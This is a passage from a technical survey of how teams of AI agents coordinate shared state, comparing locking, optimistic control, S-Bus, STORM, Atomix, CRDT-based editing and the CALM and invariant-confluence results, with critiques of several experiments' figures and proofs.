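| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 |

Uncoordinated runs were correct in 13 percent of trials. Runs with locking or optimistic control were correct far more often but lost nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Locking produced an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because agents read widely at the start and then each needed to write something the other had locked. Optimistic control restarted an agent an average of 0.95 times per trial.

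In the canary case, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds under locking. B lost its work, waited for A to finish and started again. Under optimistic control, B began by surveying the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs invalidated something B had read. B failed its final check and repeated about 32 seconds of work. With CoAgent, the pair finished correctly, one second later than with no coordination.

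CoAgent's correctness was about 5 percent below that of serial runs. In 5 of the 100 trials, an agent misjudged whether a notice it received was relevant. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but tasks with many notices would give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging each notice, it would make at least one mistake in about 40 percent of tasks with ten notices.

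Every pair of tasks was designed to conflict, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary tasks do. This design also puts optimistic control in the worst position, because that method adds little overhead when conflicts are rare. With twenty agents instead of two, the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 1 to 190, and the last-ranked agent could receive notices from nineteen others. The canary tasks took less than a minute, so the test provides little evidence about agents that work for hours. Locking also relied on CoAgent's undo routines to recover from deadlocks, so a team without such tools could not have run it safely on a live cluster.

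### S-Bus and STORM: rejecting outdated writes

Two other systems keep optimistic control but check each write, so an agent has to redo one step rather than its whole task. They differ mainly in how they find out what an agent has read.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) stores shared text in named pieces called shards, each with a version number. Agents fetch shards over HTTP, and the server logs which version each agent received. When an agent tries to save one shard, the server rejects the save if any other shard that agent fetched has since changed. In Khan's example, one agent switches a shared database schema from PostgreSQL to SQLite while another is writing a script for the old schema. The server rejects the script, and the second agent reads the new schema and rewrites the script. Agents don't have to declare what they have read, because the server records it when they fetch each shard.

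The log misses whatever an agent remembers from its own context. On Khan's main workload, 73.9 percent of reads did not appear as a fetch within the same step, compared with 7.4 percent on another workload with a single agent. Keeping the log for a whole session covered 99.8 percent of the shard uses agents reported. Khan discounts this figure because a human annotator judged that agents over-reported shard use by 49 percent. The figure also leaves out any uses the agents failed to report.

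The check does prevent outdated saves that the log can detect. When four agents planned data pipelines, 590 of 639 saves relied on outdated shards with the check off, and none of 638 did with it on. In that test, Khan did not measure whether the plans improved. When all the agents wrote to the same shard, the check made contradictions more common. They appeared in every final text with the check on, compared with 85.6 percent with it off. Without the check, later saves overwrote earlier ones and removed some of the conflicting statements, while the check preserved every agent's contribution.

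STORM, described by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, applies a similar rule to code. Every file has a version number, and the system accepts a write only if

version the agent read = current version, for every file the agent has read.

An agent whose edit is rejected receives the current file, a diff against the version it read, and a list of the other files that have changed. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's edits.

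Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries that agents must rewrite until the original tests pass. A manager agent divided the work among up to four others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM's average pass rate per library was 82.5 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for agents that worked in separate copies of the code and merged them afterwards, and 66.4 percent for a single agent. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce research papers, the scores were closer, at 74.1 for STORM, 72.7 for separate copies and 68.7 for a single agent. With the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM's average on Commit0-Lite was slightly below that of a single agent, although STORM passed more tests in total.

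Much of the gain with Sonnet may come from agents' comments rather than the version check. STORM tells agents to leave a short comment above each block they change, explaining what it is for. Without these comments, the average fell from 82.5 to 70.9 percent. The share of all tests passed fell from 46.2 to 26.6 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for separate copies, so nearly all the advantage on this measure depended on the comments.

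STORM can't block writes made through shell commands, and it rejects harmless edits when two agents change different functions in the same file. Liu and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures arose after STORM had accepted writes based on current files.

Checks of this kind would catch the replica conflict, because one agent's shutdown makes the other's reading outdated before the other acts. They would probably miss the canary, because B's reading was still current when B wrote, and A would have had to search again to find the new object. S-Bus does not track searches, and STORM's rule compares only files that the agent has already read.

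### Atomix: deciding when effects become final

Checking each write separately doesn't settle how to handle a group of actions that belong together. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. If the flight booking fails, the agent can cancel the hotel, but it can't recall the email.

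Atomix lets reversible actions run immediately and holds back irreversible ones. Once the agent has finished a group of actions, the system seals the group, which means that nobody can add anything to it. Every group has a number that gives its place in the order. For each resource, such as a reservation, Atomix also keeps a marker, called a frontier, showing how far earlier work has finished. The group becomes final only when

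frontier of r ≥ number of the group, for every resource r that the group read or changed.

At that point, no earlier work can still affect those resources, and Atomix sends the email. If an earlier group has changed something that a later group read, Atomix aborts the later group and retries it. A group normally covers one phase of reading, planning and writing, so a long task still consists of several groups, each protected separately.

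Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents cancel or modify the same retail orders in a simulated test. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs, while locks held only for single calls allowed 4.9 conflicts per run. Locks held for the whole workflow were equally safe but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average. The wait was short because the planning steps were short. With a real model, each planning step took about 700 milliseconds, and a workflow lock would block every other agent for that long.

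In a separate test with frequent faults, 57 percent of Atomix runs succeeded without leftover damage. Replaying from saved checkpoints did about as well, at 53 percent, while most of the other methods reached no more than 7 percent. Atomix also blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and delivered all 500 that should have. These results depend on developers describing each tool correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately labelled the email tool as reversible, 60 percent of the unwanted emails went out.

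### Do existing database techniques suffice?

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary transactions and locks are not enough for agents, because agents are non-deterministic, work with meaning, and use far more resources to reason than a database operation does. Non-determinism is a weak objection, since locking and optimistic concurrency control don't depend on what a transaction computes. An aborted agent may choose a different plan on its second attempt, but the result is still serializable if the system has removed all effects of the first.

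Khan's tests are also direct evidence that existing databases can provide this safety. Khan compared S-Bus with PostgreSQL in serializable mode and with the data store Redis, and none of the three accepted an outdated save in a test that produced 427,308 rejected conflicts. Khan concludes that the advantage of S-Bus is easier operation, not better conflict control. However, PostgreSQL and Redis needed an added layer to pass on what each agent had read. Similarly, in a combined test of faults and conflicts, Atomix did no better on clean runs than optimistic control or a workflow lock, within statistical error.

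The argument about overhead is stronger, but it depends on how much work a conflict destroys. In his study of the verified hierarchy, Khan found that a serializable form of snapshot isolation added about 8 percent to token use on one workload and caused no clear increase on the others. Locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with one model and up to 2.3 with another. Optimistic control added much more in the test by Lyu and colleagues, where it used 1.83 times the tokens. One likely reason is that each of Khan's transactions contained a single round of reading, generating and writing, while those in the Lyu test were whole tasks. The pairs in the Lyu test were also certain to conflict.

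Developers can therefore reduce the work repeated in each retry by keeping transactions small, but they then lose protection between transactions. Even small transactions can need many retries when many agents compete to write. In Khan's S-Bus tests, with 32 agents writing to one shard, an agent had to be allowed at least 28 retries to have a 95 percent chance of saving its work.

Existing techniques are probably enough when the shared data sit in a database, the system can see what agents read, and each unit of work is short or rarely in conflict. For long tasks that often collide, they still give correct results but may be no faster than running the agents one at a time. On live systems such as clusters, they also require someone to write undo routines. Even there, CoAgent had a moderate advantage over running the agents in turn. In the ten constructed conflicts, it took a little under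 30 percent less time but used 15 percent more tokens and produced some wrong results. A team that knows two short tasks will clash could reasonably run one after the other.

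## Data types that merge concurrent edits automatically

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, lets agents edit shared data without waiting for locks or repeating work in retries. Each participant keeps a full copy of the data and can change it immediately. The software later sends the change to the other copies, and the rules of the data type ensure that all copies end up identical even if changes arrive in different orders. Yjs and Automerge are CRDT libraries used mainly for documents that several people edit at once, and developers have begun to connect agents to these libraries.

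### Strong eventual consistency

Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, named the guarantee strong eventual consistency. It has three parts:

- An update that reaches one working copy eventually reaches every working copy.
- Every operation finishes.
- Two working copies that have received the same updates are in equivalent states, which means that every query gets the same answer from both.

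If c_i is the set of updates that copy i has received, and s_i is its state, the last condition is

c_i = c_j ⇒ s_i ≡ s_j.

Ordinary eventual consistency requires only that copies of the data agree later. A system may therefore accept an update, then roll it back after discovering a conflict. The copies generally need to vote on what to roll back. Strong eventual consistency needs no votes or rollback, so a copy can keep accepting changes while cut off from all the others.

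One way to achieve this is for copies to send each other their whole state and combine any two states with a merge function, written ⊔. The function needs three properties:

- It is commutative, x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x, so it doesn't matter whose state arrives first.
- It is associative, (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z), so it doesn't matter which states other copies combined along the way.
- It is idempotent, x ⊔ x = x, so receiving the same state twice changes nothing.

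The merged result then depends only on which states went into it. The theorem also requires that updates only ever move a state upwards, in an order where x ⊔ y is the lowest state at or above both x and y. Without this condition, an old message could undo a new update. For example, if copies hold a number and merge by taking the larger one, and one copy lowers its number from 5 to 4, the next message from a copy that still holds 5 changes it back to 5.

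Copies can also send each other operations instead of states. Concurrent operations must then commute, and the network must deliver each operation exactly once and after the operations that preceded it. Shapiro and colleagues proved that each method can emulate the other.

### A counter and a register

*A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) explains why even counting takes some care. Suppose agents on different machines count the files they have checked. If each copy holds a single number and two copies each go from 0 to 1, merging by taking the larger number gives 1 instead of 2. Merging by addition gives 2, but a repeated message then makes it 3, because addition is not idempotent.

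A grow-only counter has one entry per copy. Each copy increases only its own entry, merging two copies keeps the larger value of each entry, and the total is the sum of the entries.

| Step | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counts two files and B counts three | [2, 0, 0] | [0, 3, 0] | [0, 0, 0] |
| C receives B's state | [2, 0, 0] | [0, 3, 0] | [0, 3, 0] |
| C receives A's state | [2, 0, 0] | [0, 3, 0] | [2, 3, 0] |
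| C receives B's state again | [2, 0, 0] | [0, 3, 0] | [2, 3, 0] |
| A and B exchange states | [2, 3, 0] | [2, 3, 0] | [2, 3, 0] |

The total is 5 everywhere, and no agent's work is missing. Only one copy increases a given entry, so the larger value is always the newer one.

A last-writer-wins register holds one value of any kind, such as a setting or a whole file. Every write carries a unique timestamp, and the merge keeps the value with the later one. Taking the later of two timestamps is commutative, associative and idempotent, so all copies converge to the same value. But suppose two agents start from the same configuration file. One raises a memory limit and saves the file with timestamp 41, and the other corrects a port number and saves with timestamp 42. Every copy ends up with the corrected port but the old memory limit, a result known as a lost update.

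*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real collision between two instances of Claude Code. Each created a database migration, a numbered script that changes a database's structure, and both chose number 267. The scripts had different contents but the same filename, so the second silently overwrote the first. The article calls this the kind of problem CRDTs were invented to solve, but a CRDT that kept both files would have solved only part of it. The first script would have survived, but the project would still have had two different migrations numbered 267.

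A multi-value register keeps both values when two writes are concurrent and leaves the choice to whoever reads them. Two writes are concurrent if neither copy had received the other's write when it made its own. This definition causes trouble for agents because merging updates the copy but not the agent's context, so a copy may have received a write that the agent has not read. Suppose an agent reads a limit of 512 and thinks for two minutes, during which another agent's new value of 1,024 arrives in the same copy. When the first agent writes 600, the register treats this as an informed replacement of 1,024 and drops that value, although the agent never saw it. A tool could avoid this error by attaching to each write the version that the agent read.

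### Agreement on a broken result

The convergence guarantee applies fully to agents. The proofs assume that the processes holding the copies follow the rules, but those processes are ordinary software rather than agents. As long as every change goes through the data type's operations, the copies will agree, whether a person, a script or a language model produced the edit and however long it took.

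These data types guarantee that every copy ends up with the same value, but not that the value makes sense. Suppose one agent renames the function `parse` to `parse_config` and updates every call to it, while another agent adds a file that calls `parse`. If they worked one after the other, in either order, the code would work. If they overlap, the renaming agent may search for calls before the new file exists, and the other agent may read the old name before it changes. After the merge, every copy contains the renamed function, the updated calls and a new call to a function that no longer exists.

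Yang and colleagues argue that CRDTs are not enough for agents because CRDTs suit independent operations, while agents often depend on requirements that span several resources and must stay true while the agents reason. A requirement on a single number can also fail. If two copies of a counter start at 1 and each subtracts 1, both copies hold −1 after merging, even if the counter was never supposed to go below zero.

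Livelymerge is a programming environment that stores its objects in an Automerge document. Warth, one of its developers, gives an example in which merging destroys the data structure. A list consists of items 1 to 4, each pointing to the next. User A swaps items 2 and 3 while user B swaps items 3 and 4. Automerge applies one user's writes and then the other's, in the same order for everyone.

| Pointer from | Original | After A's swap | After B's swap | Merged, A then B | Merged, B then A |
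|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Item 3 | 4 | 2 | End | End | 2 |
| Item 4 | End | End | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| List read from item 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 4, … |

One order loses two items, and the other makes a list that never ends. If B had performed the swap after seeing A's result, B would have written different pointers and the list would have been fine. Warth attributes the failure to the merge, which "replays effects, not intents". Automerge's built-in lists avoid the problem because they record insertions and deletions instead of pointers. Warth would like programmers to be able to define such operations for their own types. One known technique replays all operations in a fixed order and skips any that would break a rule, but an operation that arrives late can then cancel work that a user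 thought was finished. Warth also reports that, with careful programming, broken structures have been rarer in daily use than the team expected.

Merging can also produce a state that no serial order would. Shapiro and colleagues describe a set in which an addition beats a concurrent removal of the same item. Suppose one agent adds library X to such a set and then removes library Y, while another adds Y and then removes X. The merged set contains both. If the four steps had happened one at a time, the last would have been a removal, so at least one library would be missing. This contradicts the claim in Shapiro and colleagues' technical report that any CRDT converges to a state equivalent to some correct sequential execution.

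According to Khan, merging can make it unnecessary to prevent agents from acting on outdated values when the agents' effects commute, as increments to a counter do. If the effects don't commute, no merge restores a serial order, and agents need locks or checks.

### The CodeCRDT experiment

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested several agents writing code in one Yjs document. An outlining agent first writes a skeleton of the program with gaps marked "TODO". Up to five other agents then claim gaps and fill them in parallel, coordinating only by watching the document change. A final agent evaluates the code and tries to repair inconsistencies.

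Pugachev ran six small web programming tasks, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a registration form, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each task had 50 runs with agents in parallel and 50 in sequence, for 600 runs in total. No merge failed, which confirms that the software worked, but the theory already guaranteed this result for any correct implementation.

Parallel agents finished three of the six tasks faster and three slower. They were 21.1 percent faster on tic-tac-toe (35.9 seconds against 45.5) and 39.4 percent slower on an algorithm visualizer (92.6 seconds against 66.4). On the slower tasks, they wrote 82 to 189 percent more code. Pugachev notes that they were faster per character on five of the six tasks, and concludes that the extra code explains the slowdowns better than poor coordination does. But writing each character faster doesn't help a user who waits longer for the program. Weak coordination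 may also have caused the extra code, since agents that can't see each other's plans may duplicate helper functions or guard against what they don't know. Both modes used the same shared document, so the experiment doesn't compare CRDTs with locks or separate copies.

In a preliminary check of 60 runs, Pugachev found semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations and mismatched types, in about 5 to 10 percent. That is only three to six runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent. The paper also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These figures can't all be right, because any mixture of simple and complex tasks would have an overall rate of at least 20 percent. Perhaps 20 percent of the conflicts came from simple tasks and 80 percent from complex ones, but the paper presents these figures as conflict rates.

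It is also unclear how many of these faults came from working in parallel. Pugachev doesn't say how many of the 60 runs were parallel, and on five of the six tasks, the parallel runs had fewer compiler errors per 1,000 characters than the sequential runs. The experiment shows that copies can agree and still contain inconsistent code, but it gives no usable estimate of how often concurrency causes the inconsistency.

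### How two agents can claim the same gap

CodeCRDT's agents divide the gaps among themselves by claiming them. When an agent finds an unclaimed gap, it writes its name in the gap's owner field, which is a last-writer-wins register. It waits 50 milliseconds and reads the field again. If its name is still there, it starts work. Otherwise, it looks for another gap.

Pugachev offers a proof that at most one agent can succeed, but it assumes that after the wait, each agent sees the value all copies have converged on. By the paper's own figures, updates took 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, so about half of them arrived after the wait was over.

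Suppose agents A and B want the same gap, each claim takes 120 milliseconds to reach the other copy, and the register's tie-breaking rule favours B.

| Time (milliseconds) | Event | Owner in A's copy | Owner in B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A writes its claim | A | None |
| 10 | B writes its claim | A | B |
| 50 | A reads its own name and starts | A | B |
| 60 | B reads its own name and starts | A | B |
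| 120 | A's claim reaches B's copy and loses | A | B |
| 130 | B's claim reaches A's copy and wins | B | B |

The register has worked as designed, and every copy now names B as the owner. But A has already been working on the gap for 80 milliseconds and has no instruction to check the register again. The proof wrongly assumes that if every copy agrees on who owns the gap, only that owner ever started working on it.

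One slow message is enough to cause a double start, because the winner of a tie always finds its own name. If both agents write at the same instant, the loser must receive the winner's claim within 50 milliseconds, which would fail about half the time at the reported median. A 200-millisecond wait would reduce the failure rate to about one in twenty, but no fixed wait removes the risk unless the network has a firm limit on delays. Ties are plausible because all the agents start together once the outline is ready. However, the paper elsewhere gives a synchronization time of less than 10 milliseconds, which would make double starts rare. Pugachev reports no count of double starts.

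A more reliable rule is to have a single authority grant the first claim and refuse any that conflict with it. CodeCRDT already sends all its updates through a central server, which could have done this. Cho and Lee (2026) built a shared workspace along these lines in *AgentRoom*. Its files are CRDTs, but an agent claims a file by calling a tool, which returns an error if another agent already holds that file. For comparison, Cho and Lee tested a setup in which agents announced their claims as free text in a chat. In one of two runs, both agents announced at once, neither noticed the conflict, and the result passed no tests.

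It is less certain that such claims lead to better programs. Cho and Lee had pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents build a financial ledger, and a language model graded the code from 0 to 1. Pairs with only a shared CRDT workspace averaged 0.575, compared with 0.544 for a single agent. Adding a prompt to collaborate raised the average to 0.588, and adding the tools for claims and messages raised it to 0.669. Each of the last two averages comes from 7 to 14 runs, so the gain from the tools could be chance. With the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, the full system scored almost the same as the shared workspace alone (0.662 and 0.657).

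Claims in AgentRoom are also advisory, so an agent can still write to a file it hasn't claimed. Runs with such writes scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.58 for runs without them. Cho and Lee suggest that the writes were often useful repairs. A refusal from a central authority prevents two agents from holding the same claim, but the evidence that this improves the finished code is weak.

### Agents as live participants in a document

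An agent that works on a document alongside people can easily erase what they type. Sim, which makes collaborative file-editing software, describes a first attempt in which each new piece of the agent's text replaced the whole document, erasing whatever a colleague had just typed. The document was already a CRDT, but the agent's software did not use the small insertions and deletions that make merging useful.

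The developers fixed this by making the agent's changes look like keystrokes. When the agent starts writing, the software takes a private snapshot of the document. It compares each new piece of text with that snapshot, works out the smallest change, and sends only that change to the live document. In one test, the agent rewrote a whole document and deleted a paragraph that someone was editing. The developers expected the person's words to vanish, but Yjs kept them and attached them to nearby text, although they may no longer make much sense in the rewritten document.

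Willis (2026), in *AI agents as CRDT peers*, makes the agent a participant with its own name, cursor and status. The agent runs on a server, so it can keep writing after the user has closed the document. It reads a snapshot, searches for a passage, places its cursor there and writes. The cursor is tied to an item in the document instead of a character count, so it stays in the right place when someone adds a paragraph above it.

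Both designs put the text in the right place, but neither keeps the agent's view up to date. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a project's costs, and the agent reads a budget of 40,000. While it is writing, a colleague changes the figure to 55,000. The summary appears in the right place and merges without conflict, but it gives the wrong budget. Sim's design even depends on keeping other people's edits out of the private snapshot, so that the software can't mistake them for changes to undo. But without those edits, the comparison can't reveal that the agent's text is out of date.

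People editing together run the same risk, but they usually type a few words at a time and can see the text changing around them. *CRDTs are not enough when your coworker is an agent*, a post by developers who built a layer of locks and approvals to address this problem, points out that agents rewrite whole paragraphs and don't notice when someone else is working in a section. Willis's agent receives the user's cursor position only with each chat message, so people can avoid the agent more easily than it can avoid them. Faster synchronization would not help much, because an update can reach the agent's copy in milliseconds without affecting the sentence the model is generating.

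A more cautious design lets agents comment on the text but not edit it. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) built such an editor for *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, and 30 people in 14 teams used it for a week. The researchers chose comments mainly because writers can feel that edits to their passages are criticism or an intrusion, and they did not measure outdated suggestions. But the design also lets a person compare each suggestion with the current text before using it, provided someone is there to do so.

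## Which requirements can be kept without coordination

Merging lets agents work without waiting, but all the copies may end up with the same invalid result. A merge can break some requirements, such as a spending limit, but not others, such as keeping a shared list of bug reports. Two results from database research identify which requirements need coordination. In distributed systems, coordination means waiting to hear from other parties before proceeding. Taking a lock or asking a server to approve a claim is coordination, but editing one's own copy of a document and sending the change later is not.

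### The CALM theorem

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two similar problems. In the first, several machines each have a partial record of which transactions are waiting for which others. A machine that finds a ring of transactions, each waiting for the next, can report a deadlock at once, because more information can only reveal more rings. In the second, the machines each have a partial record of the references between objects in memory, and they need to free the objects that no running program can reach. A machine that finds no path to an object must get information from all the others before it can safely free the object, because another machine may have a record of a path.

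The difference is monotonicity. A program P is monotonic if, for any sets of inputs S and T,

S ⊆ T ⇒ P(S) ⊆ P(T).

A program is monotonic if new information can add conclusions but never retract one. According to the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can run across several machines with consistent results and no coordination exactly when it is monotonic. Results are consistent if they depend only on which inputs arrive, not on their order or timing. Hellerstein proposed the theorem as a conjecture in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for networks of machines that run database queries.

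The proof must distinguish coordination from the ordinary exchange of data. A program counts as coordinating if its machines must exchange messages however the data are distributed, even when one machine already holds everything. That machine must still query the others to find out whether they hold more data. An agent that has read a whole repository and found no calls to a function is in the same position, because another agent may be writing a call at that moment.

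The original theorem assumes one correct output for each input, but most tasks given to agents have many acceptable results. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) generalizes the theorem to such tasks. One output extends another if it contains everything in it and possibly more. A task needs no coordination exactly when, for any set of outputs permitted so far, some single permitted output extends them all, both now and after more input arrives. Choosing a serial order for transactions A and B fails this test because A-then-B and B-then-A are both acceptable, but no schedule extends both. The system therefore has to choose one. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment, and treats locks and voting protocols as ways of enforcing it.

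The extended theorem also explains why reading from a CRDT can mislead an agent. A set can store its additions and removals as two lists that only grow, so its internal state is monotonic. The contents an agent reads from the set are not monotonic, because a later removal shrinks them. An agent that acts on an item it found there may therefore be wrong, even though every copy merges correctly.

### Invariant confluence

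Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, give a test that applies directly to invariants. It takes a valid starting state, a set of transactions, a merge function ⊔ and an invariant I, which is either true or false of any state. A state is reachable if transactions and merges can produce it from the starting state with I true at every step. The transactions are invariant confluent if

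I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) is true for all reachable states D₁ and D₂ with a common ancestor.

Bailis and colleagues proved that this is exactly the condition under which a system can do all of the following:

- keep the invariant true in every copy at all times;
- commit every transaction, unless it cancels itself or would break the invariant in its own copy;
- bring all copies to the same state eventually;
- never make one transaction wait for another.

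If the condition holds, each copy can check its own changes and merge. If the condition fails, there are two valid states whose merge is invalid. Suppose two servers that can't reach each other run the transactions leading to those states. Each server has only the information it would have if it were running alone, so it has to commit. When the connection returns, the merge breaks the invariant.

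The problem can arise when two agents share a budget of 100. Each records its payments in its own copy, and merging the copies combines the records.

```
  Start:      0 spent
  A's copy:   60 spent               valid
  B's copy:   60 spent               valid
  Merged:     60 + 60 = 120 spent    over the limit of 100
```

The merge loses no payment and every copy agrees on the total, but the agents have overspent by 20. If they had worked one after the other, the second would have found only 40 left.

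Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this failure with three agents that shared a cap of 60 cost units. Each agent checked the cap, called Claude Haiku 4.5, and then recorded the cost of 23. All three passed the check before any had recorded a cost, so they spent 69. This happened in all 30 runs, but the runs were nearly identical by design, so they demonstrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how often it occurs. With a cap of 69 or more, the same faulty code never overspends, so a test with a generous budget would not reveal the fault. Khan also found 11 cases of this race condition in a catalogue of budget problems he compiled from public GitHub reports.

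The table applies the test to common requirements. The result for the log follows from the definition, and the other results come from Bailis and colleagues.

| Requirement | Change | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| A log keeps every entry | Append an entry | Yes |
| Names are unique | Agents choose the names | No |
| Names are unique | Software adds a prefix reserved for each agent | Yes |
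| Numbers are consecutive | Add a numbered item | No |
| Every reference has a target | Add targets or references | Yes |
| Every reference has a target | Delete a target | No |
| Every reference has a target | Delete a target and everything that refers to it | Yes |
| A total stays under a limit | Increase it | No |
| A total stays under a limit | Decrease it | Yes |

The second row applies to the two coding agents that both created a database migration numbered 267. Prefixes would have made the names unique, but migrations must also run in an agreed order, which prefixes don't provide. Bailis and colleagues had the same problem with TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve requirements needed no coordination, and the other two concerned consecutive order numbers. Their prototype therefore gave each order a temporary unique name and assigned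 the real number just before committing. Waiting for numbers took less than 0.2 percent of processor time. Agents could likewise write migrations under temporary names and get the numbers when their work is merged.

References stay valid when agents only insert records, because merging insertions never removes a target. Deletion can break them, because one agent may delete a department while another adds an employee to it. Deleting everything that refers to the department makes the references valid again, but it also deletes the new employee's record. In a code repository, the same rule would keep references valid by removing a module together with the code another agent had just written to use it.

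### Dividing a limit in advance

The shared budget can become safe if someone divides it before the agents start. Each agent gets 50 to spend freely and has to ask only if it wants more. The invariant is now two separate limits,

spent by A ≤ 50 and spent by B ≤ 50,

and a merge can break neither, because each concerns only one agent's payments. Together they keep the total at or below 100.

Database researchers developed this idea for situations much like those agents face. In *The Escrow Transactional Method*, O'Neil (1986) wanted long-running transactions to update a record without shutting out other users. In *The Demarcation Protocol*, Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994) describe safe limits for each site as "lines drawn in the sand". The limits can change, but the order of the steps matters. If A needs 60 and B has spent only 30, B must lower its limit from 50 to 40 before A raises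 its limit to 60. If A went first, the two could spend up to 110 between them.

A drawback of dividing the budget is that one agent may have units left over while another runs short. In Khan's experiment, the software set aside 31 units before each call, a cautious estimate of what the call would use. Splitting 60 units equally among three agents gave each 20, so none of them could make a call. A single shared budget protected by a lock let one agent proceed. When Khan raised the budget to 100, each agent's share rose to 33, and all three finished within the limit. Shares also shrink as teams grow, so twenty agents dividing 100 units would get only 5 each.

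Some limits can hardly be divided among agents. If one of two database replicas must stay up, only one can be shut down at a time. If agent A is allotted that shutdown, agent B always has to ask before shutting down a replica.

Khan's locked version also shows that coordination can be brief. An agent held the lock only while reserving its 31 units and released it before calling the model, so the other agents didn't have to wait during the call. It returned any unused units afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, makes the same distinction between a check and a reservation. A check before a call rejects anything that can't fit but reserves nothing, so two agents can both pass it. A reservation sets aside the maximum the call may use, and the system later releases what wasn't used. If the amount used is unknown, the system counts the maximum as used.

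### Common kinds of agent work

In *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, Ju (2026) applied the CALM theorem to teams of agents. Three models attempted ten business tasks, ten times with an orchestrator that passed work between agents and resolved conflicts, and ten times with separate agents whose outputs were joined together. Four tasks required the agents to allocate a shared resource, such as a budget or staff, and none of their uncoordinated results were valid. Four other tasks only required combining independent contributions, such as parts of a security audit, and 90 to 100 percent of their uncoordinated results were valid. Coordination fixed most of the allocation tasks, but coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as uncoordinated ones.

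The complete failure of the allocation tasks goes beyond what the theorem predicts. Uncoordinated agents can't guarantee a valid result on a non-monotonic task, but they may still reach one by luck or by asking for little. The complete failure therefore also depends on how the tasks were set. Ju notes that dividing a resource beforehand can make a task monotonic. Ju also classified 65 business workflows and found 74 percent monotonic, but three of ten rechecked workflows changed category when Ju split them up differently, so the percentage depends partly on how the work is divided.

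Ju offers a short list of questions for everyday use. Agents need to coordinate if they draw on a shared pool, if something must be absent, if one agent's output can make another's wrong, or if a result depends on the specific content of another agent's output. If none of these applies, the last question is whether the outputs can always be combined validly. Ju deliberately chose questions that err towards too much coordination.

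**Claiming tasks.** A rule that each task has at most one owner can't be kept without coordination, for the same reason that unique names can't. Any scheme that lets agents claim tasks without waiting for an answer allows double claims, so a better choice of delay would not rule out the race in CodeCRDT, where two agents could start on the same gap. In Cho and Lee's test, all seven runs with a claim tool that reports conflicts succeeded, though seven runs are too few to establish a rate. Another option is to assign tasks in advance, which may leave one agent idle while another is overloaded. A team could also relax the rule so that each task needs *at least* one owner. Double claims would then waste work but break nothing, provided the results can coexist.

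**Collecting findings.** Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, discusses an experiment by Ou, Vaduguru and Fried in which agents planned trips using a shared notebook that they could only add to. With the notebook and an orchestrator, 25 percent of plans passed, compared with 7.5 percent for a single agent. According to Meiklejohn, the notebook worked without heavy coordination because it is monotonic. Monotonicity explains why the notes need no locks, but not why the plans improved, since it doesn't make the notes true or the plan affordable. Agents also need to word notes so that later findings can't contradict them. "Hotel X cost 80 when checked on Monday" stays true whatever else they find, but a cheaper hotel may turn up after an agent writes "Hotel X is the cheapest".

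Declaring the collection complete is also non-monotonic, because another finding may still arrive. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a remedy for online shopping carts, where a late addition could miss the checkout. The checkout message lists every earlier change to the cart, and each server waits until it has processed them all. A main agent could similarly list the reports it expects from its sub-agents and start the summary only when all have arrived.

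When an agent changes an interface by renaming a function, new calls to the old name can break. It is safe to add the new function and keep the old one, and agents can then update calls in their own time. Only removing the old function needs coordination. Until it is removed, the project has to maintain both versions, and an agent that fixes a bug in one may overlook the other.

**Deleting "unused" resources** poses the same problem as freeing memory. An agent may find a storage volume that no service uses while another agent is writing the service that will need it. Searching more thoroughly would not help, because the evidence that the volume is needed doesn't exist yet. A safer method is to mark the volume for deletion and remove it only after every agent has confirmed that it doesn't need the volume. Hellerstein and Alvaro recommend doing such clean-up in the background, where waiting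 doesn't delay other work.

### When nobody has written the requirement down

The canary case fails the test of invariant confluence. A's repair of geo is valid in a copy that has no canary, and B's canary is valid in a copy where geo still runs the bad image. The merged state has a repaired service and a canary with the bad image, which breaks the rule that they must match. An engineer could have seen in advance that the two tasks needed coordination if the rule had been written down, but it arose only with B's task and nobody had recorded it.

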